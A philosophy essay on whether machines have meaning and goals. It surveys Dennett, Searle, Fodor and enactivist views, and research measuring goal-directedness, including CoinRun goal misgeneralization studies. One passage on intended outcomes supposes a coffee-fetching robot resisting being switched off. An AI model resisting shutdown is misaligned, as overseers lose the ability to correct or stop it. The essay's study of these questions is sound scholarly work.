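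The vending machine does nothing else with coins, so we can only go by its owner's wishes. Bennett concludes that the machine is a bad guide to more complicated things. It does not even have a goal, because it does nothing to get coins into itself. Dennett answers that he deliberately chose an example even worse than the thermostat, so that nobody would dispute what to say about it. He challenges his critics to name a feature of more complicated cases that introduces a different principle.

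Varied behaviour seems to be such a feature. Imagine a robot in the United States that collects coins and spends them on electricity. It cannot tell a Panamanian quarter-balboa from a quarter by weight or size, and the shop where it buys electricity refuses quarter-balboas. After several refusals, the robot learns to look for the Panamanian design and throws those coins away. We then have good reason to say that accepting them earlier was a mistake, even if the robot's owner collects Panamanian coins and was delighted to get them. This counts against premise 2, that a sophisticated machine's meaning depends on the purpose people built it for.

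Bennett still gives history a role, because we need some reason to expect that an animal that has found food in many ways will also find it in a new situation. Either evolution or the animal's ability to learn is reason enough for Bennett, so a machine that learned but never evolved could have beliefs and wants.

### Searle and Fodor on artefacts

Searle accepts premises 1 and 2, since he holds that a computer's intentionality depends on its programmer's, whereas human intentionality is intrinsic. He can also accept that human beings evolved. So he has to reject premise 4 and say that human thoughts do not get their meaning from what natural selection built brains to do. This position is consistent, but he must then explain where their meaning comes from and why a machine could not get it in the same way. His Chinese room argument is meant to show that running a program is not enough to produce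 meaning. If the argument works, it also applies to machines that learn by running a program.

Fodor tried to explain meaning and error without mentioning purposes. Suppose someone mistakes a cow for a horse and says "horse". As Dennett reports the theory, the cow could make them say this only because the word was already connected with horses, whereas horses would make them say "horse" even if cows never did. This one-way dependence is supposed to make calling the cow a "horse" a mistake. Dennett asks what stops "horse" from meaning "horse or other four-legged animal that looks like one", in which case there was no mistake.

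Even if Fodor can answer that, his theory does not obviously exclude artefacts. A blurred picture of a badger may make an image classifier answer "panda" only because pictures of pandas already do. If so, the classifier seems to meet Fodor's condition, and it does not matter that engineers built it. Fodor's remark to Dennett was only about artefacts "like that", so he could agree about the vending machine and still reject premise 2.

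Dretske rejected premise 2 outright, because he thought that learning could give the robot's states functions that nobody had assigned.

### Is natural selection the right kind of source?

Derived meaning depends on someone who designs, uses or interprets a thing, and natural selection is not a designer, user or interpreter. Philosophers who base meaning on selected-effects functions can therefore accept premise 3 and reject premise 4. A vending machine's state gets its meaning from the thoughts its engineers had about quarters before they built it. Our thoughts about horses can't have got their meaning from natural selection in this way, because natural selection has no thoughts. On this view, our meaning is original because it comes from selection without a designer.

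Much of this disagreement is about the word "original". Dennett accepts that meaning has to start somewhere and that it starts with a process that represents nothing. Calling human meaning original for that reason does not show that it is always definite or that people have special authority over it, which are the claims Dennett most wants to reject.

But an argument by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, reported by Vermaas and colleagues, shows that the disagreement is not only verbal. She holds that whether an artefact is malfunctioning depends on what its designers or users intended. If the same is true of a heart, natural selection must have intentions, which it does not. If it is not true of a heart, organisms and artefacts differ exactly where Dennett says they are alike.

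Dennett can reply that a designer's intentions often do not matter for artefacts either. Someone who buys an old iron to hold a door open has a doorstop, whatever its maker had in mind. But the iron is a doorstop because of what the buyer wants, so the example only replaces the maker's intentions with the buyer's. Vermaas and colleagues argue that there are two design stances. One assumes only that a thing's parts have functions, and the other adds a designer with beliefs and goals. Natural selection supports only the first, while a road sign's borrowed meaning requires somebody with beliefs and goals. Premise 4 seems plausible partly because the phrase "built for a purpose" covers both cases.

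A training method is like natural selection in that it keeps whatever connections reduce the error, without understanding what they represent. Unlike in natural selection, people choose what counts as an error. So a trained machine's meanings are not clearly derived or underived, and we need to ask which of them come from the people.

### Derived from what?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa find four claims in Dennett's discussion: human beings lack original intentionality, they have only derived intentionality, there is no distinction between the two, and original intentionality does not exist. These claims conflict. If there is no distinction, human beings cannot have one kind and lack the other. And if nothing has original intentionality, it is hard to see what ours could derive from. *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post, quotes John Haugeland's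 version of this last point, which is that some intentionality must be original, just as an image in a photocopy must ultimately come from something that is not a photocopy.

Dennett names natural selection as a starting point, so he can answer Haugeland by dropping the claim that nothing is original. He can also drop the claim that there is no distinction and say only that human beings and robots are on the same side of it. This position is consistent, but it still depends on premise 4.

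Adams says in a comment on the blog post that he and Aizawa reject that premise because they think Dennett confuses two kinds of derivation. A state is causally derived if some process produced it and gave it its content. It is semantically derived if it means what it does because another mind intended it to mean that. Natural selection makes human thoughts causally derived, but their meaning would be borrowed only if they were semantically derived.

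Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, make a similar point about mental images. Nobody could have pictured a car before people invented cars, but it does not follow that the image gets its meaning from the inventors. They add that a community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender, because everyone can see which flag they are talking about, but cannot agree on what a group of nerve cells will mean, because people have no way to pick out the right cells.

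This last difference does not apply to machines, because engineers can read every number in an image classifier. But finding a pattern does not let them decide what it means. Suppose the engineers agree to change the output label "panda" to "teapot". The printed label then means teapot, and the classifier gives the wrong answer for every panda. Whatever the engineers agree, the pattern inside the classifier still occurs in response to pictures of pandas. The label's meaning is therefore semantically derived, but the pattern's meaning, if it has one, seems to be only causally derived.

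A stricter definition of derived meaning, quoted from Haugeland in a comment on the same blog post, gives a similar result. He calls a state's intentionality derived only if it comes from something else with the same content. When the robot in Dennett's story plans a route around a valley that flooded in 2250, the plan does not copy a thought of its designer's, because the designer never thought about that flood. However, this definition counts too little meaning as derived. A pocket calculator often displays a sum that nobody has ever thought of, but its digits mean numbers only because people decided that they should. The meaning of the robot's plan would be derived in the same way if engineers had assigned a meaning to every symbol on its map.

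Adams says that a machine with a mind would have to use symbols that mean something to it because of its own interactions with its environment. A calculator does not meet this requirement, and neither would a robot given a complete set of ready-made symbols, but a robot that learned which of its internal states go with deep water might. So the distinction that Adams and Aizawa use to defend human meaning also gives a reason to doubt premise 2.

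In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary questions whether the distinction between derived and underived representations matters. Adams and Aizawa concede that the two differ only in how they got their content, not in the content itself, so Menary concludes that the difference is not important for cognition. Dennett similarly remarks that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper. Either list can get someone to buy milk. But whether a machine's meaning is its own is a question about where that meaning came from, so the distinction still matters here.

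### Why a heart is not like a corkscrew

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, attacks premise 3 instead, arguing that natural selection does not give things functions the way designers do. Nanay says that when we call a computer's intentionality derived, we mean that the programmer's work is enough to explain it, not just that it is part of the explanation. A shirt is white partly because its owner avoided spilling coffee on it, but nobody would call its colour derived.

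One of Nanay's two objections relies on Sober's claim that selection does not explain why any particular individual has its traits. Nanay treats that claim as unsettled because other philosophers reject it.

The other objection starts from a corkscrew. Its maker designed it to open bottles, and this is enough to explain why opening bottles is its function. My heart is different, because natural selection acted on my ancestors' hearts and not on mine. Their history gives my heart a function only if mine is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers three ways of deciding this:

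- **By function.** Hearts are the organs that have the function of pumping blood. But function is what we were trying to explain, so this is circular.
- **By shape and structure.** Fish hearts and crocodile hearts are built differently, and a badly deformed heart is still a heart.
- **By descent.** An eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian are related by descent, but one is a wing and the other a leg. We could count only recent ancestors. To decide how recent, however, we would have to ask when selection began to favour the limb for something else, and Nanay thinks that this brings function back in.

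Nanay concludes that computers have derived intentionality in a sense in which people do not.

If this argument works against Dennett, it also means that biologists can't explain the heart's function by the selection of earlier hearts, as Millikan and Neander try to do. We can also resist the argument from descent. We can trace the eagle's forelimbs back through its ancestors and find that selection has recently favoured them for flying, without first deciding whether to call them wings. That is a fact about the ancestors, and we can establish it before saying anything about the function of this eagle's limb, so it is not clear that the explanation is circular.

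Nanay does not claim to have shown that computers cannot think, and by the paper's own test, the meaning of some patterns in machines that learn is not wholly derived. This holds even if premise 3 is false and human beings and machines get their functions in different ways. A programmer's work may be enough to explain why a chess program has the function of calculating moves, but not why a certain pattern in an image classifier responds to pandas. The programmer could have written the same training program and run it on pictures of ships, and the pattern would then have responded to something else. Someone chose the pictures, but often without knowing which features of them the network would use.

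## Can behaviour show that a machine has a goal?

On Dennett's intentional stance, a machine has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it has one. This leaves open which goal to suppose and how good the predictions have to be. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to answer both questions with tests that anyone could run on a machine or an animal.

### Disturb it and see what stays the same

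The control theorist William Powers proposed one of the first behavioural tests for goals. His *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) argues that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. A driver in a gusty wind, for example, keeps moving the steering wheel so that the view of the lane stays the same. To find out what a system controls, an experimenter should guess which quantity it is, disturb that quantity, and see whether the system's actions cancel the disturbance.

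Powers tried this on people. Each subject held a handle that moved a bar of light up and down a screen, while a computer added a slowly changing random disturbance to the bar's position. When Powers asked subjects to keep the bar in the centre, it strayed by only about 2% of its full range. The handle's movements mirrored the disturbance, typically with a correlation above 0.99 in magnitude, although subjects could detect the disturbance only through the bar. The bar's position typically had a correlation below 0.1 with either the handle's movements or the disturbance. A psychologist looking for whatever correlates with behaviour would therefore have dismissed the bar's position, even though the subjects were watching it.

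In another experiment, the handle moved four bars at once, and each bar also had its own disturbance. The subject picked one bar to hold steady. To identify it, Powers compared how much each bar moved with how much it would have moved if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated. If the handle and the disturbance each contribute a variance of 100, a bar with a variance near 200 is not under control, but one with a variance of 4 is. As a check, Powers covered the steady bar with cardboard, and the subject lost control of it. Covering the other bars made no difference. This check would exclude a marble in a bowl, which also resists a push, because the marble has no sensor to cover.

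The test works well on the heater whose sensor reads three degrees too high. If an experimenter warms the sensor with a lamp, the heater lets the room get cold, so it controls the temperature at the sensor, not in the room. The test is less good at finding the target, which Powers defines as the value the quantity has when nothing disturbs it. The proportional heater settles at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 20 when it is 20 outside, so its target depends on which weather we count as no disturbance.

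Powers also asked subjects to hold some other feature of the four bars constant, without saying which. A subject could keep two bars level with each other while both moved, or keep three in a straight line. Powers counted at least 16 features that the handle could control, one at a time. An experimenter who checked only the position of each bar might conclude that a subject keeping two bars level was controlling nothing. The experimenter has to think of the right feature before the test can confirm that the subject is controlling it.

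### The coin at the end of the level

The same difficulty arises with machines that learn. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and earns points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The networks learned to reach it, but their behaviour fitted at least three goals: getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right.

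When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. Getting the coin was therefore not its goal, although nothing else had ever earned it points. To test whether its goal was to reach the end wall or to move right, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases, but the part of the system that predicts reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The agent's moves therefore suggest that its goal was to move right, while its predictions suggest that it was to reach the wall.

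Even reaching the coin is weak evidence of wanting it, because an agent that only runs right will often reach it too. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that the difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues compare the ambiguity to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is to infer a reward from behaviour. Behaviour can never distinguish some rival rewards. If the coin were worth 20 points instead of 10, for example, the best way to play would be the same. Other rival rewards lead to different behaviour, but only in situations the observer has not seen yet.

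The same ambiguity affects what a system learns. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a more deliberate method, in which an adversary chooses the training levels where the system falls furthest short of the best possible score. Pursuing the wrong goal tends to lose points on these levels. In a maze game where the cheese is usually in the corner, agents trained this way learned to go for the cheese rather than the corner, even when the cheese was elsewhere in only 1% of the original levels.

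### Changing what actions do

Moving the coin changes the agent's situation but not the effects of its actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing those effects. It defines an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions had different effects.

In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right and ends up on that side with probability 0.75, but otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the wrong side with probability 0.75, these two chances swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the change will then choose left, while a mouse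 that simply goes right will still choose right.

To make this exact, Kenton and colleagues give every variable in a causal model a mechanism, which is the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. The mouse's choice counts as a decision if two things are true:

- Its mechanism changes in response to a change in the mechanism of something the mouse values for its own sake, such as getting the cheese.
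- It no longer responds to that change if the choice is cut off from all its effects.

The method also distinguishes ends from means. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice. The mouse therefore valued being on the right only as a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt had its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat on its own also fails the test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.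 Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning system as an agent when the training process is included, but not, in general, the frozen network that results.

The adaptive controller passes this test without its designer's help, because it would change its estimate if the plant began to triple its input instead of doubling it, but it fails Butlin's conditions. An image classifier also seems to pass if we include its training, because it would learn different answers if the trainers swapped two labels. Adapting to the effects of one's outputs is evidently easier than learning to act now for the sake of a later result, which Butlin requires.

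The result also depends on which variables are in the model. If the researchers leave out the cheese, the mouse will appear to want to be in a certain position rather than to get the cheese. And a system that fails to adapt may still have a goal but be unable to detect that its actions now have different effects.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a related idea to separate intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get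 the money but not to destroy the car. By the same definition, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to resist.

### How goal-directed is a mouse?

A measure can also show how strongly behaviour supports a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base theirs on the intentional stance. For a proposed goal, they consider a range of model agents that pursue it with different levels of competence and otherwise behave as randomly as possible. They pick the model that best predicts the real system and compare its predictions with random guessing. For each decision, the score is the average of

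log(probability the model gave to the action taken) − log(1 / number of possible actions)

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, sees which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese. Using natural logarithms, the model's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

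| Chance of going towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because the measure shows how unlikely the result is to be accidental, not which outcome the mouse wants.

An ordinary thermostat that always makes the better of its two choices would get the highest possible score for keeping a room near its set point. But by Kenton and colleagues' definition, it is not an agent unless its designer is considered as part of the system. The score depends on how well a goal predicts what the thermostat does in its usual surroundings, whereas the definition depends on what the thermostat would do if the heater worked differently.

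MacDermott and colleagues also tested policies on a 4-by-10 grid. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, an optimal policy's score fell because more policies could succeed. But the score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best predicted the policy. The optimal policy led to the nearest target squares, so it looked like the policy of an agent whose only goal was to reach those squares.

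Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without assuming a particular goal. They compare how likely a policy is to arise from picking a reward at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it with how likely it is to arise from picking a policy at random. In small decision problems, the policies that scored as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and moved to a wider range of states. The measure can suggest that a system is pursuing a goal, but it doesn't identify the goal.

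### A goal for every behaviour

Behaviour cannot show that a system is an agent if we place no limits on the goals and beliefs we may ascribe to it. This follows from a result by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They treat a system as a rule that produces outputs, possibly with some randomness, in response to its past inputs and outputs. An observer imagines an environment that responds to these outputs and may produce a "success" signal, which the system cannot detect. This environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants. The interpretation is allowed if the system acts optimally, meaning that no other rule would have a higher chance of producing at least one success in that environment.

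McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has an interpretation of this kind. Some interpretations are trivial. For example, if success is impossible, every way of behaving is equally good. They also prove that if a system's behaviour involves no randomness, there is an environment in which that behaviour is the *only* optimal one. The observer imagines an environment where any other behaviour would rule out success. We could then say that a rock stays still because it believes that moving would make success impossible.

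McGregor and colleagues show that we cannot exclude such interpretations by requiring a system's beliefs to change sensibly as it receives new inputs. If a system is optimal for one imagined environment, its later behaviour is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, with the added assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. That assumption is reasonable for a system that needs only one success, because nothing it does afterwards matters.

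McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework cannot tell useful interpretations from useless ones. The practical tests do this by limiting the possible goals in advance. MacDermott and colleagues, for instance, can exclude a system's own actions from the things it might want. Otherwise any deterministic system would get the highest score for wanting to do exactly what it does.

Langosco and colleagues limited the possible goals in a small maze to reaching particular squares. They then compared how well a policy's movements were explained by the hypothesis that it was pursuing such a goal and by the hypothesis that it was a device with no goal. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that always went to where the target used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. These results are useful, but they depend on a list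 of goals that the researchers chose because they already had some idea of what goals such a system might have.

### Comparing moves with an inner map

A system can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings, even if it is pursuing the goal we have in mind. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. They discuss a proof by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that differences between a system's model of the world and reality limit what we can learn about its goals from its behaviour.

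Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate to a target square on grids of different sizes. Like the researchers who studied the Sokoban network, they trained a probe on the model's internal activity, in this case to recover its map of its own position, the target and the walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal.

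This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Two of the four possible moves often lead towards a given square, so even a map with a randomly placed target would make some mistakes look sensible. The recovered map predicted an average of 82.5% of the model's moves, compared with about 87% for the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to treating a blurred map as if it showed single positions. The figure rose when they counted a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions, but that makes any map fit better. Altering the model's activity changed its moves only when they altered every layer at once. The experiments on the Sokoban network gave clearer evidence that an inner plan affects what a system does.

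In another test, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Langosco and colleagues had found something similar in agents that trained where keys were scarce and then kept collecting keys they did not need. In such cases we should not expect the one goal a system was given to explain everything it does.

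Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make inspection part of the definition of agency, so an observer must be able to trace an agent's actions to its beliefs and preferences. Such tracing is easy for the models they discuss because the people who write them label each belief and preference, but trained networks don't come with these labels.

Wilson and colleagues also measure empowerment, which is how much a system's actions can affect what it observes next. If three actions reliably lead to three different observations, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If they all lead to the same observation, it is zero. A system could have high empowerment without trying to achieve anything, so empowerment is a better measure of its opportunities than of its goals.

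### Is the goal the machine's own?

A test that correctly identifies a machine's goal can still leave open whose goal it is. Powers thought that people set the target of an artificial control system from outside, whereas an organism sets its own, and that "purpose" was another name for a target set from within. But disturbing a room's temperature gives the same result whether the thermostat's owner set the dial, an engineer fixed the setting in the factory or the machine chose it. To tell these cases apart, we have to find out where the setting came from.

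Kenton and colleagues' test comes closer to showing that a machine has a goal, because it can distinguish adaptation by the machine from adaptation by its designer. A machine that changes its own methods when they stop working depends less on its designer than a thermostat does. However, an adaptive controller changes its methods only to reach a target that somebody entered, so this ability does not make the goal its own.

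If whether a machine is an agent depends on its history, as Butlin thinks, behaviour cannot even show which machines are agents. No behavioural test could distinguish a frozen DQN from a frozen imitator that makes the same move as the DQN on every screen.

In CoinRun, the designers wanted the network to get the coin, but it ran past the coin, so its goal was not simply theirs. This does not show that the goal was the network's own, since a heater with a bad sensor also holds a room at a temperature nobody chose.

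## Must a thinker or agent be alive?

Few people would say that a heater with a bad sensor wants the room at the temperature it holds. One explanation is that the heater is not alive, so nothing matters to it. If that is right, feedback and training will never make a machine an agent unless it also comes to resemble a living thing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) also denies that feedback or training would be enough, but his reason concerns computer programs, not life.

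### A man who follows rules

The target was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story does not mention this. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to match the symbols he receives with symbols to return, by shape alone. The people outside call the symbols he receives "stories" and "questions", and the symbols he returns "answers". His answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

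A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he would still understand nothing. This answer is less decisive than it looks, because a system inside a person can do things the person knows nothing about. Searle adds that if a program with the right inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since we can also describe digestion as information processing. That is a good objection to anyone who thinks such a program is enough, but theories such as Dretske's and Shea's require more.

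### A camera and a changing rulebook

Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that anyone who adds these causal connections with the world already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states.

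If the Chinese room controls a robot, the man inside can no longer take in the whole system by memorising the rules, because the camera, the legs and the things in front of the camera remain outside him. Those connections are part of what would make the robot's states about anything. His ignorance of them therefore shows little about the robot, just as a person can know about hamburgers even though no single nerve cell in their brain does.

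Learning seems at first to make no difference to whether a system understands. Searle holds that a person could follow any purely formal principles without understanding anything, and a learning method is a set of such principles. Suppose a man follows a rulebook that contains the parameters of an image classifier. He receives pictures encoded as symbols. After labelling each one, he receives the correct label, also as a symbol, and uses the error to adjust the parameters. After a million pictures, he can use the book to label pandas correctly without knowing that any of the symbols relate to pandas.

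This shows that running a program is not enough, even if the program learns, but Dretske never said it was. On his theory, what a state means depends on its history as well as the program, so he can agree that no program is sufficient by itself and still say that a robot with the right history has beliefs. To exclude that robot, we would need a reason to think its history is not enough, and the man's ignorance is not such a reason.

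### The powers of a brain

Searle thinks that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical structure, and that anything else that produces it must have equivalent causal powers. In his view, a system of water pipes that copied the pattern of nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain would lack those powers. But he says that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could obviously think, and that Martians made of different stuff might think too. He compares the question of whether different materials could produce thought to the question of whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

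Chemists know what photosynthesis produces, so they can check whether another substance produces the same thing. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a chip produces intentionality, and "the causal powers of the brain" is only a label for whatever in the brain turns out to produce it.

The Chinese room argument also does not apply to machines that run no program, such as Watt's governor and Ashby's homeostat. Searle notes in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that we define thermostats and carburettors by their physical effects, but computers by the 0s and 1s that somebody assigns to their states. On the textbook definition, he says, even the wall behind him is running a word processor, because some pattern of molecules in it matches the program. He accepts that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but thinks that symbols would still depend on an interpreter. In 1980 he had asserted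 that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is false, and was open about giving no argument for it.

### What a bacterium does for itself

Enactivists argue that agency and mind grow out of the way living things maintain themselves. Froese, in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, reports Ezequiel Di Paolo's view that robots with bodies improve on older AI but still lack something fundamental to organisms. Di Paolo would therefore agree that a camera and legs are not enough, but his reason has nothing to do with symbols.

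Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions for agency:

- The system marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by making its own membrane. A gas in a container has no such boundary, because the container holds it together.
- It is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting.
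- It regulates this activity by norms of its own. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person who has them, but they aren't attempts to achieve anything.

A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three.

The second condition is hard to define in terms of energy, because a gliding bird acts even though the wind does most of the work. It is also hard to define by what happens during a movement. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way after the first instant. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the conditions. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its surroundings, and Q the constraints on how they affect each other:

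dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

So far neither side is special. But at certain times an agent changes some of the constraints, p, in a way that depends on its own state:

Δp = H(S)

The diver's muscles push the body off the cliff, so the ground no longer holds it up. Gravity then pulls the body down, but the diver brought about the change.

The norms in the third condition come from self-maintenance. The chemical reactions in a cell make its membrane, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that the reactions need. If either process stops, the cell falls apart, so there are things it has to do regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain functions in the same way. The heart's function is to pump blood because the other organs need that blood to maintain themselves and the body, and the heart needs those organs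 in turn. Unlike a selected-effects function, which depends on ancestors, this kind depends only on how the body works now, so the heart of Swampman, the accidental duplicate with no ancestors, would have a function as soon as it started beating.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that such systems involve a special form of causation, with goals in place of equilibria. A marble in a bowl rolls to an equilibrium, while a cell has to work to stay out of one. This difference seems real, but a flame is partly like the cell, because it lasts only as long as its heat keeps vaporising its fuel. The third condition therefore has to explain why a cell, unlike a flame, ought to keep going.

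### Why a thermostat's norm fails

A heater also keeps something out of equilibrium by stopping the room from cooling to the outdoor temperature. But it maintains the room rather than itself, since a cold room does the heater no harm. The owner sets the target temperature, and Barandiaran and Rama say that designers or users normally assign artefacts their goals.

Suppose the thermostat's electronics stop working below 15 degrees. It then keeps itself working by keeping the room warm, and its need for warmth doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. It still fails the full definition, which requires a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The thermostat's wiring needs no such support and could spend years in a drawer without harm. Even if we relaxed this requirement, the thermostat's own norm would be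 to stay above 15 degrees, and the 20 degrees set on the dial would still be the owner's norm.

### Habits in place of metabolism

Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits might form a network that sustains itself, as a metabolism does. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), uses their conditions for agency to argue that groups of people, and people together with their machines, can be autonomous agents. This doesn't make the machine an agent by itself, since each of these systems includes human beings.

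Barandiaran and Rama develop the suggestion about habits. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. Repeating a habit strengthens whatever in our nerves, muscles and surroundings supports it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But habits depend on each other, as reaching for a fridge door depends on keeping one's balance. In their view, a web of habits can hold together or break down, so behaviour has norms distinct from the body's need for food and warmth.

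Barandiaran and Rama also address a problem that arose for Sarosiek's regulators. If a system's goal is whatever state it settles into, the system can never fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They therefore require a goal to shape behaviour from beginning to end. The agent has to start because of the goal, and adjust or find another way when something interferes. If it fails, it has to try again or move on to something that makes sense given its other goals. In one of their examples, a party guest who wants ginger ale looks in the refrigerator, the pantry, a shop and finally a café. A robot that halts at the end of a task may just have reached its last instruction, so halting doesn't show that it was trying to finish.

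Barandiaran and Rama's main evidence is a mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a failure of coordination, in which the habit of reaching for A conflicts with what the infant has just seen. They can call it a mistake without mentioning natural selection or what the experimenter wanted.

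This describes the mistake well, but it does not show that the standard comes from self-maintenance. Reaching for A strengthens the habit of reaching for A, so if the standard is maintaining that habit, the infant has succeeded. The reach is a mistake only because the infant wants the toy. To explain why the toy sets the standard, the theory would have to show that finding it does more than the habit does to maintain the infant's whole web of behaviour, and the experiments do not test that.

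This proposal is more permissive about robots than a metabolic one. A robot could have habits that grow stronger with use and fade without it. Suppose it practises gripping only when it has walked to an object, and walks mainly to fetch things. If its walking deteriorated, its gripping would soon fade too. Such a robot might have norms of its own even though people made its body and supply its electricity. Barandiaran and Rama might require more, since they stress that in animals a living body supports the web of habits. DQN in training meets the condition only partly, because the designers' score, not the rest of its behaviour, determines which of its connections survive. A frozen network is further from meeting it, since none of its failures can change it.

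### Machines with something to lose

Engineers can also try to meet the enactive demand directly, by building machines that maintain themselves. A simple case is a robot vacuum cleaner that, when its battery runs low, uses the remaining charge to drive back to its dock and recharge. Ashby chose the limits that his homeostat stayed within, but nobody has to decide that an empty battery will stop a robot, so it is hard to dismiss the robot's need for power as just another assigned goal.

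Enactivists can answer that a robot has little at stake when its battery runs out. It stays intact and can be recharged, whereas a starved cell decays and cannot be restarted. It is not obvious, though, why this difference should matter so much. If we made the robot's circuits dissolve whenever its battery ran out, it would be more fragile, but it would be strange if that alone made it more of an agent. A robot that made and replaced its own parts would be a better candidate for agency, and nothing in the 2009 definition rules it out.

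Self-maintenance might also give a machine fewer goals of its own than defenders of the idea hope. Charging could be a robot vacuum cleaner's own goal, but cleaning would still be its owner's goal unless the robot needed clean floors to keep running.

### Burge and the whole organism

The philosopher Tyler Burge connects agency with organisms for a different reason. Pollon (2019) explains in *Agency in the Natural World* that Burge wants an account of "primitive agency", which requires no beliefs or intentions and probably extends to single-celled creatures such as paramecia. Burge's examples include swimming, eating, mating and navigating. The whole organism does each of these in a coordinated way, and they come from its central capacities for behaviour rather than purely from a subsystem.

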